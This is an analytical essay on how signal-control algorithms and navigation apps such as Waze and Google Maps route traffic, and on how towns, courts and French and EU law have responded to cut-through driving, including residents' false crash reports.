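Many newer signal controllers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out timings in a simulator and learns which ones earn the highest reward. The reward is the objective, written as a formula. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of such controllers for groups of junctions and found that only two included pedestrians in the reward. The most common reward used only the length of the vehicle queue. Their own controller's reward instead penalizes the number of people delayed, whether on foot, in a car or on public transport. In simulations of seven traffic scenarios in Melbourne, the controller delayed fewer people than the alternatives.

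Poudel and colleagues trained a controller for eight signals on a road through a university campus in Charlotte, North Carolina. For each group at a junction, they multiplied the number waiting, *N*, by the longest wait, *W*, and scaled the result by the number of approaches, *d*:

*Q*(vehicles) = *N* × *W* ÷ 8*d*  *Q*(pedestrians) = *N* × *W* ÷ 10*d*

The penalty is *e* raised to the power *Q*, so it grows very fast as waits lengthen. With traffic at twice its observed level, the controller cut the average wait from 42.6 to 20.5 seconds for vehicles and from 6 to 2 seconds for pedestrians, compared with fixed-time signals. Since both waits fell, the result suggests that fixing poorly timed lights can help one group without delaying the other. But this was a simulation of a campus with about eleven pedestrians for every vehicle, and it did not compare the controller with another adaptive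 system.

The researchers chose the 8 and the 10 by experiment, to keep the numbers in a workable range, but they also act as weights. At a junction with four approaches, eight cars with a longest wait of 20 seconds give a *Q* of 5 and a penalty of 148. Eight pedestrians in the same position give a *Q* of 4 and a penalty of 55. A city that adopted this formula would be valuing a waiting car at well over twice a waiting pedestrian in that situation, perhaps without realizing it. It would also be counting a full car the same as one with only a driver. *DeCoR* (2026), which uses a similar reward and also designs the street layout, has explicit weighting coefficients, so officials would at least know which numbers to debate.

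### Google's Project Green Light

Most cities don't have the cameras that Surtrac needs. Google's Project Green Light, launched in 2023, offers them a cheaper way to improve their lights. According to Google Research's *Green Light*, the project uses driving trends from Google Maps to infer a junction's existing cycle and green split and to model how cars stop and start there. It then recommends changes, such as a few more seconds of green for one direction. The city's engineers review each recommendation and can apply it in as little as five minutes. Unlike Surtrac, Green Light doesn't control the lights from second to second.

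Google reports a potential for up to 30 percent fewer stops and up to 10 percent lower emissions. These figures are best cases, not averages, and the emissions figure comes from a model that treats all traffic as one type of vehicle. Engadget reported a higher figure of up to 18 percent for emissions and air quality in a Manchester test. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025) still described the results as early numbers, when the project covered 18 cities and 114 junctions in Boston alone.

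Randomized trials should provide stronger evidence. If engineers can change a signal plan in five minutes, they could alternate the old and new plans in randomly chosen weeks and record pedestrians' waits as well as drivers' stops. Arora and Kuznetsov (2025), in *Introducing Mobility AI*, write that such trials are often infeasible for transport policies, so Google compares places with similar traffic. That is true of something like a congestion charge, but a signal plan is easier to change.

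According to Google Research, Green Light's plans are meant to improve traffic flow for everyone on the road, including buses, and to cut emissions. The air quality argument is a good one, because people waiting at the kerb breathe the polluted air and benefit when fewer cars stop. Google reports that pollution at city junctions can be 29 times higher than on open roads, and that half of the emissions there come from traffic accelerating after a stop. Surtrac's pilot also got its funding to improve air quality. A bus on the main street benefits from sharing the cars' green, but a bus on the side street, as in the example above, may wait longer.

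Engineers can also program an adaptive system to favour buses, as Karen Lightman, who directed the Carnegie Mellon programme that worked with Pittsburgh on Surtrac, noted in Mobility Lab's *In Pittsburgh, machine learning improves traffic for all road users* (2018). She said that engineers can show what the technology can do, but policymakers have to set the priorities. This division of labour is fair as long as the engineers tell policymakers how each option would affect every group. Both benefits would shrink if smoother roads attracted more cars, a possibility that Seattle's officials agreed to check on Mercer Street.

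Vancouver's Green Light pilot began on 17 July 2026 and will run to the end of 2027. According to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026), the city pays nothing, keeps full control of its signals and can leave with 60 days' notice. The city chose Google without competitive bidding because the service relies on Google's own data. Google will not connect to the city's signal systems or receive its timing plans, so it has to infer the timing from traffic.

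Under these terms, the city can reject any change that is bad for pedestrians, but its engineers would need to know which changes those are. Google measures the stops it saves drivers, and its driving data doesn't show who is waiting to cross. The engineers do have each junction's cycle length and walk times, so before approving a recommendation, they could use the formula above to estimate how much it would add to pedestrians' average wait.

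## How towns closed or slowed their streets

A town can't change a navigation app's objective, but it can change the roads the app searches. In *Bay Area transportation experts say apps may make traffic worse*, Olney (2018) quotes a Google statement that local authorities are free to add speed humps and traffic lights or change speed limits, and that Google Maps will take the changes into account in every route.

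### What each change costs the people on the street

In the four-road example, a crash made a local street three minutes faster than the highway. Suppose a resident lives halfway along that street, three and a half minutes from either end, and every road takes the same time in both directions. The town has three main options. It can add speed humps or long red lights, which raise the travel time the app assigns to the street. It can ban turns from the county road into the street, which removes the connection between those two roads in the app's network. Or it can close the street with a barrier just past the resident's house on the way to D, which removes that section of road from the network.

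| Change to the street | Local route from A to D, after the crash | A to home, ordinary morning | Home to D, ordinary morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 min | 8.5 min | 3.5 min |
| Humps that add four minutes | 16 min | 10.5 min | 5.5 min |
| No turn from the county road | no route | 12.5 min | 3.5 min |
| Barrier past the house | no route | 8.5 min | 17.5 min |

The highway takes 15 minutes after the crash, so any of the three changes keeps the app's drivers on it. But each change also lengthens some of the resident's own trips, even on mornings when the app wouldn't have sent drivers down the street. The humps work only if they add more than three minutes, and after a worse crash they wouldn't add enough. A four-minute penalty inside the app would have the same effect on its routes without slowing anyone on the street, but towns can't set one.

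When Leonia, New Jersey, closed its streets to outsiders, Kelcie Ralph, a planning scholar at Rutgers University, favoured slowing them instead. In *Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (2018), Ralph suggested narrower streets, one-way streets and barriers that divert traffic, so that waiting in line for the bridge to New York would be quicker than driving through town. Residents would have had to live with those changes all day, whereas a town can limit a turn ban or a long red light to rush hour.

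### Fremont's turn bans and long red lights

Fremont, California, lies between the jobs of Silicon Valley and cheaper housing beyond the hills. When Interstate 680 slows, commuters cut through the city. About 40 percent of the cars on one part of Mission Boulevard, a main road parallel to the freeway, were passing through, according to the city's *Taming Traffic in Fremont*.

Fremont banned certain turns at peak hours in four neighbourhoods, and police ticketed drivers who ignored the signs. Follow-up studies found 70 to 90 percent less cut-through traffic there. The city had also joined Waze's data-sharing programme, which the city newsletter credited with keeping drivers on the freeway. Ackermann, Solomon and Schiesel (2020) interviewed Fremont's staff for *Cut-Through Traffic Mitigation Research*, a review for Alexandria, Virginia, of nine local programmes. They concluded, however, that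 the apps stopped routing drivers through the residential streets only when the turn bans and signal changes took effect.

After the turn bans, many of these drivers still left the freeway but stayed on the main streets, Hans Larsen, the public works director, told Government Technology. So the city lengthened the red lights on parts of Mission Boulevard during the afternoon commute. The engineers were adding delay on purpose, the reverse of what Surtrac does in Pittsburgh. "We are going to punish you by delaying you at our traffic signals," Noe Veloso, a city traffic engineer, told Olney. Larsen estimated that traffic on those streets fell by roughly 50 percent as a result.

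All of these figures come from the city, which published no comparison with similar streets elsewhere. It also reported 33 percent less congestion around Mission Boulevard by late 2017, but by then the city had added stop signs and the state had switched on meters that made drivers wait before rejoining the freeway, so the total doesn't show how much each measure contributed. Still, it is hard to attribute a drop of 70 percent or more exactly where the city banned the turns to anything else.

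The red lights also delayed local people. Ackermann and colleagues report longer trips for residents and businesses along Mission Boulevard and for people on side streets that had never had a cut-through problem. Some of them wanted the old timings back. Turn bans have a similar drawback, though people may think the bans are worth it. In the *Traffic Relief Pilot Program Feedback Survey* (2019) from Foster City, also in the Bay Area, 58 percent of respondents thought the city's left-turn bans had reduced cut-through traffic, and 56 percent wanted to keep them.

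Researchers at Berkeley told ABC7 News, in *Navigating through the politics of Fremont traffic* (2019), that Mission Boulevard would have saved a commuter ten minutes a decade earlier but now saved about one. Wardrop's user equilibrium predicts this smaller time saving, but it doesn't help the people beside the road, because the cars are still there.

Google told the city that it would not recommend leaving the freeway to save less than five minutes. Such a threshold would work like a penalty on the local route. But Veloso showed the station an example of Google Maps recommending Mission Boulevard to save three minutes.

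Weekday traffic on Paseo Padre Parkway, another of Fremont's shortcuts, fell from 12,100 vehicles in September 2019 to 7,600 two years later, according to the City of Fremont's *Paseo Padre Parkway Improvements Project*. The city had put stop signs there years before, so the more likely causes are the widening of Interstate 680 in October 2019 and the pandemic.

### One street after another in Southern Shores

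Tourists heading for beach towns farther north jam the roads in Southern Shores, North Carolina, on summer weekends. Many leave the highway at South Dogwood Trail and cut through on narrow residential streets. In June 2018 the town tried banning the left turn onto that street for a weekend, and brought the ban back in later summers. A police report covering two days of the ban found slightly less traffic on Dogwood Trail and more on two other streets, according to Walker's *Weekend ban on left turns from U.S. 158 to South Dogwood Trail*. Some residents thought the remaining cars were going faster because the road was emptier.

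Drivers coming from the south could still turn right onto the same street. The ban applied to residents too, according to OBXToday's *Southern Shores alters weekend left turn ban schedule at Dogwood Trail*. Waze agreed to show eight closures around the town.

In 2021 Southern Shores added four more no-left-turn locations, then barricaded three streets to all but local traffic. One was Sea Oats Trail, which had gained traffic during the earlier turn ban. The Coastland Times' *Southern Shores to try closing medians to ease traffic problems* (2021) reports that the council then decided to close gaps in the median of another road. In 2022 the town blocked Hickory Trail for two weekends, and the town manager called the demand on other streets "unbearable" in The Coastland Times' *Southern Shores assesses traffic*. The police chief said officers could not stop drivers for passing a "Local Traffic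 Only" sign or because they suspected the drivers lived elsewhere.

None of this gave tourists another way north. In its *Proposed Traffic Mitigation Plan* (2022), the town continued to campaign for a new bridge, the mid-Currituck Bridge, and proposed further closures. The state proposed rebuilding the junction of the two main roads, but appeared to have dropped the idea by August 2026 after public opposition, according to Tabb's *NCDOT proposal for NC 12 and US 158 seems doomed* (2026).

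Turn bans worked better in the Woodridge neighbourhood of Bellevue, Washington. Ackermann and colleagues report that left turns on the shortcut fell by 75 to 80 percent and that traffic fell on most of the neighbourhood's streets. They think the bans worked because Woodridge has few entrances, so drivers who lost one shortcut had no other nearby. In a town with a dense street grid, an app can usually find another shortcut.

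### Leonia closes its streets to outsiders

Leonia is a small borough near the George Washington Bridge, which carries traffic between New Jersey and Manhattan. From 22 January 2018, its council closed about 60 streets to most outsiders for nine hours every day. Olohan, in *Concerns over Leonia road closures*, gives the original hours as 6 to 10 a.m. and 4 to 9 p.m. To spare residents the inconvenience, the council let them keep using the streets, along with anyone travelling to or from an address in Leonia. Other drivers faced a $200 penalty or up to 15 days in jail.

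The police chief told the Associated Press that Waze had changed its map to show the closures (*Little town near New York shuts its streets*, South China Morning Post). Mayor Judah Zeigler said that far fewer cars were backing up on the streets, but he gave no figure (*New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'*, WNYC, 2018).

Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer from nearby Edgewater who drove home through Leonia, sued the borough on 30 January. In March the state's attorney general told Leonia to stop enforcing the closures, according to The Press Group's *Leonia road closures called 'legally invalid'*. The state's transportation department joined the case in June, and on 30 August Judge Peter Bariso declared the ordinances void.

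In *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*, Bariso (2018) struck down the borough's street closures on fairly narrow grounds. The state must approve any local traffic rule that affects a state road, including any rule that applies at a junction with a state road or within 500 feet of one. Leonia had closed every street on the eastern side of Grand Avenue, a state road, without approval. The borough asked the judge to strike down only those closures, but he refused because too few would remain to serve their purpose. He also wrote that no state law gave boroughs the power to create "no through" streets.

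Judge Bariso ordered Leonia to take down its signs and tell Waze that the streets were open, CBS News reported. In September the borough passed two revised ordinances, which together covered about 55 streets, and asked him to let the old closures stand until the state had reviewed the new rules near state roads. He refused. He had to compare the harm to each side, and he found that Leonia's residents merely had to leave for work or school a few minutes earlier, while many drivers would suffer more if the closures continued. His comparison counted only delay, partly because the borough had not claimed any other harm in its request.

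The state's transportation commissioner then rejected the revised ordinances without examining Leonia's evidence, relying on a 1955 attorney general's opinion. In March 2020 the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court sent the case back, holding in *In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17* (2020) that the commissioner had to review the supporting documents before deciding. She did so and rejected the ordinances again in October. The same court upheld that decision in April 2022, more than four years after the streets first closed.

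### What the state was trying to maximize

Under New Jersey law, the commissioner doesn't have to approve a local traffic rule unless an investigation suggests that it would serve "safety and the expedition of traffic on the public highways". This is in effect an objective for the state's roads with two terms, safety and keeping traffic moving. Residents count as drivers and as people a car might hit, but the noise outside their windows isn't included in either term.

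Leonia argued for a broader objective that would let towns adopt traffic rules to promote the community's health, safety and welfare. The court thought the borough's arguments deserved little discussion. The statute also lets the commissioner strike down a rule that places an undue burden on state highways or affects the flow of traffic on them. A small highway delay can therefore count against a closure, with no credit given for making a street quieter.

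A state has good reason to oversee through traffic, because each town has an incentive to send it elsewhere. In 2018 the transportation department warned that traffic problems would follow if towns across New Jersey could pass similar ordinances. Weehawken, near the Lincoln Tunnel, already restricted two streets on weekday mornings or at similar commuting hours, and its mayor told CBS News that the morning commuters had gone back to their old route. But a state can prevent towns from passing on traffic and still consider residents' other losses in its decision.

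Leonia also lost on the evidence. *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, 2022) quotes the commissioner's finding that Leonia had complicated traffic patterns at peak hours, but that the state's counts did not show they were caused by drivers leaving the highways for local streets to reach the bridge. The borough cited a statement from its police chief and three years of traffic counts, but it relied heavily on a report from 1998, long before Waze existed. It also did not supply the certification from its own engineer that the law required.

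The state's finding is less conclusive than it sounds. The opinion gives no figures and doesn't explain how the department traced the trips, which can't be done with an ordinary roadside count. The finding is also hard to reconcile with Zeigler's report that the streets cleared once outsiders stayed away, although the mayor offered no counts and some of the missing drivers were probably customers. The judges asked only whether the commissioner had reached a reasonable decision supported by substantial evidence, and they deferred to the department's expertise.

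### Leonia's neighbours and its shops

Some of Leonia's traffic seems to have moved to Englewood, the next city north. A week into the ban, an Englewood councilman said in CBS New York's *I Totally Changed My Life* that about two dozen cars had come down one street in ten minutes after Leonia turned them away. That rate is nearly 150 cars an hour, but it comes from one politician's observation of one street, and Englewood had no earlier count to compare it with.

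Englewood residents also lost their route through Leonia. Some said a three-minute trip now took 45 minutes. Leonia's police chief replied that Englewood residents were completely free to use the road, but one resident said officers had turned her away twice. Englewood eventually hired a lawyer to oppose the closures. Olohan (2018), in *Englewood 'In Limbo' as Leonia Street Fight Continues*, reports Zeigler's response that 16 of the 19 people who complained at a meeting lived on a single block. That suggests the harm was concentrated, but it may still have been large for the people on that block.

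The ordinance allowed customers into Leonia, but the borough's modified "Do Not Enter" signs scared them away. A restaurant manager told WNYC that diners worried about the $200 fine could easily eat in other towns. Scores of merchants marched to the borough hall in February. Mayor Zeigler promised friendlier signs but described the owners' evidence of lost revenue as anecdotal. Nobody seems to have compared sales before and after the closures.

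These problems all arise because the rule depends on the purpose of a trip. A police officer at a junction can't tell a diner from a commuter without stopping the car, and an app that shows the street as closed routes both of them elsewhere. It is unclear how many drivers the police fined. The borough's attorney said the ban was never enforced, according to News 12 New Jersey, but ABC7 News reported that officers had ticketed non-residents. If the attorney was right, any drop in traffic came from the signs and the altered map.

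### Exemptions with a government behind them

Resident exemptions are lawful where a higher level of government allows them. Falls Church, Virginia, gives permits to people who live on or near three restricted streets, and in 2019 the state legislature let Fairfax County do the same. Ackermann and colleagues report that a Fairfax street qualifies only if it has at least 150 cut-through trips in each direction, the support of 75 percent of neighbours and the approval of the state's transportation department. The county had only three such restrictions. The legality of these exemptions does not settle whether residents should have a special claim to a public street.

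Tyrol, the Austrian state on the northern side of the Brenner Pass, applied a similar rule to a much larger area. In 2019 it began banning through traffic from leaving the motorway to get around jams on busy weekends, first around Innsbruck and then in other districts. Police at the exits turned back drivers who had no local destination. Tyrol's state government made the rule itself, whereas Leonia had to ask its state for permission. Germany's transport minister threatened legal action, because many of the drivers were German holidaymakers.

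The Tyrolean bans keep cars out of villages by making them wait on the motorway. The police can count the drivers they turn back, but not those who stay on the motorway after hearing of the ban or seeing the exit closed in an app. Measuring the full effect would require comparing traffic counts in the villages on similar weekends with and without a ban.

### London's low-traffic neighbourhoods

London has much better evidence on displaced traffic. In 2020 its boroughs began creating large numbers of low-traffic neighbourhoods, which use bollards, planters or cameras to stop cars from driving through a residential area. Cars can still reach every address from one side or another. These schemes repeat the barrier from the four-road example until there is no way through the area. Where the barrier is physical, nobody has to judge who is a local, but residents have to take a longer route for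 some trips.

Thomas and Aldred (2024), in *Changes in motor traffic in London's Low Traffic Neighbourhoods and boundary roads*, collected traffic counts for 46 of these schemes in 11 boroughs. Traffic on streets inside the schemes fell by almost half on average. Traffic on the boundary roads rose by less than 1 percent on average, so most of the traffic that left the inside streets did not move there. Some drivers may have switched to walking or cycling, made fewer trips or taken a route farther away.

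Boundary roads varied a good deal around that small average, with traffic rising on about half of them and falling on the others. The counts also come from the pandemic years, when traffic was changing for many other reasons. A worsening queue can go undetected in a vehicle count, because few cars pass the counter when traffic is at a standstill.

Injuries are easier to compare over a long period. Furlong and colleagues (2025), in *Low traffic neighbourhoods in London reduce road traffic injuries*, studied 113 schemes using police records from 2012 to 2024. Injuries inside the schemes fell by about 35 percent compared with what the researchers would have expected without them, and deaths and serious injuries fell by a similar proportion. They found no clear change on the boundary roads, where injuries should have risen if the schemes had merely moved dangerous traffic there.

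Critics have argued that these schemes protect well-off streets at the expense of poorer people on main roads. *Equity in new active travel infrastructure* (Aldred, Verlinghieri and colleagues, 2021) examined who lived in the schemes introduced in 2020. Across London, people in the most deprived quarter of areas were 2.7 times as likely to live in one as people in the least deprived quarter, though the pattern varied within boroughs. This contradicts the claim that the benefits went mainly to rich areas, but it doesn't show that people on a particular boundary road were as well off as their neighbours inside.

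### When the next street is in another town

Moving traffic can reduce the total harm, depending on where it goes. Take two similar streets that each carry 10 local cars an hour and 100 diverted ones. If the town closes one street to through traffic and all its diverted cars move to the other, the average noise level falls by about 10 decibels on the first and rises by about 3 on the second. But if the cars move to a street that had only 10 an hour, the noise there rises by as much as it fell on the first, so the closure only shifts the harm from one group of residents to another.

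Voters on both sides of a London borough's barriers usually live in that borough, so people on a boundary road can vote against the councillors who approved the barriers. Englewood residents had no vote in Leonia's council elections. New Jersey law requires a town to notify neighbouring towns before adopting a rule that affects their roads, but it doesn't give them a vote on the rule.

Several of the local governments that Ackermann and colleagues studied stopped treating streets one by one after finding that this pushed traffic into other neighbourhoods. West Palm Beach, Florida, discourages closures and turn bans and tries to slow traffic throughout the city. Fremont turned its attention to the region's housing and public transport, and sought a coalition of Bay Area cities to ask for state rules on the apps. France has since regulated navigation services through a national law.

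## Laws, agreements and protests aimed at the apps

Closing a street changes the map that a routing app searches. France has instead tried to change how apps choose routes, while leaving the streets open to every driver. Elsewhere, towns have asked app companies for help, and some residents have sent the apps false reports.

### France's secondary roads

The French rule began in March 2021 as an amendment to a climate bill. Zulesi (2021) argued in *Amendement n° 6015* that some route planners were sending drivers around traffic jams on secondary roads not built for heavy through traffic, and that this disturbed quiet residential areas and schools. The stated aim was to stop a useful tool from causing new "externalités négatives". The rule became part of article 122 of the law of 22 August 2021, which created article L. 1115-8-1 of the transport code.

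The article gives navigation services four duties, according to a report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, on the law's application. They must show the traffic restrictions in low-emission zones, tell users about restrictions on lorries, and rank the routes they suggest by environmental impact. They must also not exclusively favour the private car or the mass use of secondary roads unsuited to heavy through traffic.

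The environmental ranking can work against the protection of secondary roads. A service has to display each route's greenhouse gas emissions alongside its time and distance, though it can put the figures for nitrogen oxides and particles behind a link. All these figures are totals for the trip, so they don't show who breathes the exhaust. A shortcut through a village may well produce lower emissions than a queue on the motorway, and would then rank higher.

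Decree 2022-1119 of 3 August 2022 sets out how a road gets its protection. The authority in charge of traffic, usually the mayor within a town, can label a road "secondary" if it isn't meant for intensive through traffic. The label has to fit within the area's mobility plan, if there is one. It then goes into BD TOPO, a national map database run by the mapping agency IGN, and navigation services have to take it into account continuously. The government described these steps in October 2023 in *Circulation routière sur les territoires et assistants de navigation*, its reply to a written question from Dominique Potier, a member of parliament.

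Services may disregard the label during events on the main roads that the government listed: closures, accidents, roadworks, temporary traffic management measures, and weather that affects the road surface or visibility. Ordinary rush-hour jams are not on the list, so the label should still apply on a normal morning. But a rule with this exception would not have protected Hall Lane on the day of the crash on Interstate 84. The exception is reasonable when a motorway is blocked and drivers need another way through. However, the list sets no minimum severity, so a minor collision or months of roadworks could lift the protection just when the side road becomes attractive to drivers.

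### Effort, mass use and who checks

Compliance with the decree's central sentence is hard to test. Under it, services "s'efforcent" (make an effort) to offer a route that avoids the "usage massif" (mass use) of secondary roads. French lawyers distinguish a duty to try from a duty to achieve a result, and this looks like a duty to try. A town that counts 300 cars an hour on a labelled road has therefore not shown that any company failed to make an effort.

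Mass use is also the sum of many trips, while an app handles one request at a time. The sentence gives no number for what counts as mass use. If three apps each send 100 cars an hour down the same road, each company can say that its own share isn't massive, and none of them knows the total.

A service might also comply without putting the better route first. If a jam made the motorway three minutes slower than a secondary road, an app could list the secondary road first and the motorway second. Its operator could then argue that it had offered the driver a route that avoids the secondary road.

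The law is even looser, because the word "exclusively" in Zulesi's amendment applies to secondary roads as well as private cars. Read literally, it would let an app favour secondary roads most of the time. The government seems to take a stricter view, since in its 2023 reply it left the word out and described the rule as a ban on favouring mass use of secondary roads.

An hourly cap on the through trips that one service may send down a labelled road would be easier to enforce. The company could count those trips in its own records, and an inspector could request routes at busy times and check the results.

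In May 2023, nine months after the decree, Potier complained that local officials still saw far too many goods vehicles on secondary roads. He wrote that the apps were still sending drivers by the shortest or fastest route, past schools and hospitals and along narrow shopping streets. He gave no traffic counts. It is also unclear whether the companies were ignoring any labels. When the government replied five months later, the portal through which local authorities would edit BD TOPO was still only a project, so many labels may never have reached the apps.

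In its reply, the government described a way to check compliance only with the rules on lorries. DiaLog, a database then in development, would show authorities which of their lorry restrictions the navigation services had included. Authorities could report omissions after a waiting period that the government had yet to set. The reply mentioned no penalty for companies that failed to comply.

### What European law requires

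European law is firmer, at least about data. Since 1 January 2025, the European Commission's *Delegated Regulation 2022/670* (2022) has required providers of real-time traffic information to "process and include" authorities' traffic restrictions, circulation plans and temporary traffic measures at no extra cost to users. The duty covers whatever authorities publish in machine-readable form through a national access point, a single place to find a country's road data.

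The regulation defines a circulation plan as a permanent measure that traffic managers design to guide traffic in response to permanent or recurring problems. A list of secondary roads to avoid at rush hour seems to qualify. If a French town published such a list through the access point, services would have to include it, not just make an effort to.

The meaning of "including" a plan is less clear. An app that includes a turn ban stops recommending the turn. But if a plan favours the motorway, a company might claim to have included it by displaying a notice in its app, even if the app still ranked the village road first. The preamble supports a stricter reading, since it calls for services to reflect road authorities' priorities, but a preamble doesn't create a duty by itself.

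The regulation doesn't require authorities to write circulation plans or digitize them, so it doesn't help a town whose plan exists only on paper. The draft *Décret relatif à la numérisation des données et informations de circulation*, from France's Ministère de l'aménagement du territoire et de la décentralisation, would require designated road authorities to digitize the traffic information they already have.

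Each member state must assess whether companies comply. It can ask a company for a declaration backed by evidence and must check such declarations at random, but the regulation sets no fines. A French law of 30 April 2025 gave the job of assessing compliance to the country's transport regulator, the ART, and France submitted detailed rules in April 2026, according to the European Commission's notice *Draft decree implementing Article L.1513-3 of the Transport Code* (2026).

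The draft, the French Ministry of Spatial Planning and Decentralisation's *Decree on the arrangements for implementing Article L.1513-3 of the Transport Code*, would require a declaration by 15 January each year and give the ART unrestricted access to the relevant road data. That would be better than waiting for mayors to complain. However, the draft doesn't mention article L. 1115-8-1. The ART would check whether companies supply and use road data as the European rules require, not whether they try to keep drivers off secondary roads.

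The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, may be better suited to harm that builds up over millions of recommendations. The European Commission designated Google Maps a "very large online platform" in April 2023. Google must therefore assess and reduce systemic risks from the service's design, including its algorithms, or risk fines of up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

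But the risks listed in the act concern illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, public security, gender-based violence, public health, children and personal well-being, and none of them mentions traffic. A regulator could argue that exhaust and noise on a village street are a risk to public health, or that sending cars past a school is a risk to children. The argument is a stretch, because the preamble's examples of health risks are disinformation campaigns and addictive design. So the act covers the company and its algorithms, but probably not cut-through traffic, unless the Commission or a court reads it broadly.

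### What towns can ask the companies to do

Without a law, a town has to rely on what the companies offer. Under Waze for Cities, a free data exchange, local governments tell Waze about closures and roadworks and receive drivers' reports of jams and crashes. This helps when the app's map is out of date, but the town doesn't learn how many drivers Waze sent down a particular street and has no say in how the app ranks routes. Fremont joined the exchange, and the apps still sent drivers down its residential streets.

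A town can also ask for a street to be reclassified, since road type is one of Waze's published ranking factors. This may work if the map wrongly shows a residential lane as a main road. But if the map already shows it as a local street, there is nothing to correct, and the app may still route drivers onto it when the highway is slow enough.

The companies generally hold that public roads are open to everyone, so an app may recommend any street that a driver may legally use. Google's statement that towns can slow their own streets fits this view. A good argument for it is that if companies protected streets on request, the best-organized residents would probably get the quietest streets. Also, a company that hid Leonia's streets from outsiders would have privately imposed a restriction that a judge had ruled the New Jersey borough could not impose itself.

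But a driver's right to use a street doesn't oblige a company to recommend it. Anyone could still drive down a street that the app had ranked second. Waze's ranking factors and penalties already favour some legal routes over others. The companies could also solve the fairness problem more easily than their position suggests, by applying one published rule to all local streets and refusing individual requests.

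In a 2021 report for the Safe Routes Partnership, an American group that promotes walking and cycling, Johnson, Lieberman and colleagues warned that apps were sending drivers along children's routes to school, on streets that planners had deliberately kept away from major roads. Waze did add school zone alerts, but these only caution drivers who are already on the street. To keep drivers away, an app would have to add a routing penalty to those streets during the hours when children walk there. A city could easily supply the list of streets and hours, though a company could decline to use it.

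While light-rail construction disrupted its main roads, Bellevue, Washington, banned turns at two entrances to a neighbourhood for three months, a measure that didn't depend on the companies' goodwill. Johnson and colleagues explain that the city chose turn bans because navigation services can't suggest a movement that a sign prohibits. Traffic fell at the site, and the city saw no evidence that it had moved elsewhere.

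Voluntary arrangements are also hard to check. Johnson and colleagues write that to measure cut-through traffic properly, a city needs to know where and at what time of day each trip on a street began and ended. The app companies and firms that sell phone location data probably have this information. The report recommends written agreements that specify which data each side will share. Without Google's records, Fremont couldn't tell how often Google Maps departed from the five-minute threshold the company had described.

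In France, Article 109 of the same 2021 law entitles local transport authorities to relevant data from navigation services, so that they can judge whether their policies are getting people out of cars. The Assemblée nationale reported that the right still had no practical effect by early 2023 because the government hadn't issued the decree defining the data. European privacy rules also require users' consent even for anonymized data if it comes from a tracker. Many users might refuse, leaving the authorities with a less representative sample.

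A draft of the decree went to the European Commission in November 2024. According to the Commission's *Projet de décret relatif aux services numériques d'assistance aux déplacements* (2024), the data would be users' locations. The Commission's *Réaction de la Commission à la réponse d'un État/Pays membre* (2025) shows that the two sides were still corresponding about the draft in spring 2025, about two years after the decree's original planned date.

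### False reports from residents

Timothy Connor, the Maryland resident who had confirmed that Waze was sending drivers down his street, made false reports to the app every rush hour of a wreck, a speed trap or some other blockage there. He had read about people doing this in Southern California, according to *Waze vs. Residential Neighborhoods* (Brasuell, 2016). Waze eventually noticed and stopped registering his reports. It also suspended users it suspected of tampering with the map.

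A false crash report is probably hard to keep up on a busy street, because drivers who ignore it pass through at normal speed and their phones send data showing that the road is clear. The trick should last longer on a street with few drivers, but residents there have less need of it. Researchers have also proposed using software to imitate many phones stuck in traffic, which would feed the app false speed data.

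Kulynych and colleagues treat such acts as a response by people a system does not account for. They use the term "protective optimization technologies" for tools that let affected people change a system's results by altering its inputs, without the provider's cooperation. These tools may remove a harm, reduce it, move it to where it does less damage, or expose it.

Two of the paper's reasons are persuasive: people who live with a harm usually know more about it than the company does, and the company may have no incentive to fix it. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, by the same researchers, favours regulation, taxation and democratic control to hold providers responsible for the harms they cause, and proposes outside intervention where these are missing.

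A third, weaker reason comes from Kulynych and colleagues, who argue that a provider exposes its need to stay in control when it acts to defeat such a tool. But Waze would have good reason to block false crash reports even if it cared only about its drivers' safety, so blocking Connor reveals little about its motives.

### Slowing a town by calculation

The paper's worked example on traffic involves no false reports. It shows how a town government could choose which of its own streets to slow. Let *t\** be the time a trip takes on the highway. The town wants every path through its streets to take at least that long, at the lowest cost:

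minimize the sum of *c*(road) over the roads it slows, subject to *t*(path) ≥ *t\** for every path through town

Here *c* is the cost of changing a road, which the researchers set to the road's length. Slowing one short bridge may be enough if every path crosses it, but if there are several separate paths, the town has to slow a road on each. Mathematicians call this a shortest-path interdiction problem, and standard software can solve it for a small town.

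The researchers tried this on maps of Leonia and the French town of Lieusaint, with travel times estimated partly from Google Maps. They assumed that Waze sends drivers through the town whenever that is faster.

| Town | Highway speed at which Waze starts using the town | The same, if the town can slow roads by up to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Leonia | 31 mph | 19 mph |
| Lieusaint | 16 mph | 10 mph |

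If Leonia were allowed to add only 25 percent to the travel time on each road, drivers would stay out until the highway slowed to 26 mph. Larger delays protect the town in worse jams, but they also lengthen residents' trips, more so in Lieusaint than in Leonia. No solution works once highway traffic stops, because any street where traffic is moving is then faster.

The routing program treats a false delay of three minutes the same as a real one. A false report could therefore keep drivers out without slowing anyone who lives on the street, which helps explain its appeal to residents. But it misleads people who rely on the map, such as a courier with a delivery there. If false reports become common, drivers may also start to doubt true ones.

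### Objections to acting from outside

Kulynych and colleagues concede that their method would probably send the diverted cars to other towns, and a false report may send cars down another residential street. Voters can at least hold a council accountable for closing a road, but Connor's neighbours on other streets had no say in what he reported and probably didn't know about it.

The harm can also move to people in a different position. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* describes Uber drivers who switched off their apps together to make the system raise prices, then switched them back on to collect the higher fares at their riders' expense. In the other case study by Kulynych and colleagues, a simulated group of people took out and repaid carefully chosen loans so that a bank's model would stop wrongly rejecting applicants with little money. Ten such loans prevented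 nine wrongful refusals, but the model also approved more people who would not repay.

Providers may call all this gaming the system. Kulynych and colleagues reply that they mean cases of social injustice, where the people acting are the least equipped to deal with the system's effects. That defence is reasonable for low-paid drivers or rejected borrowers, but weaker for homeowners in a comfortable suburb who want less traffic outside, especially if the cars end up on a poorer street.

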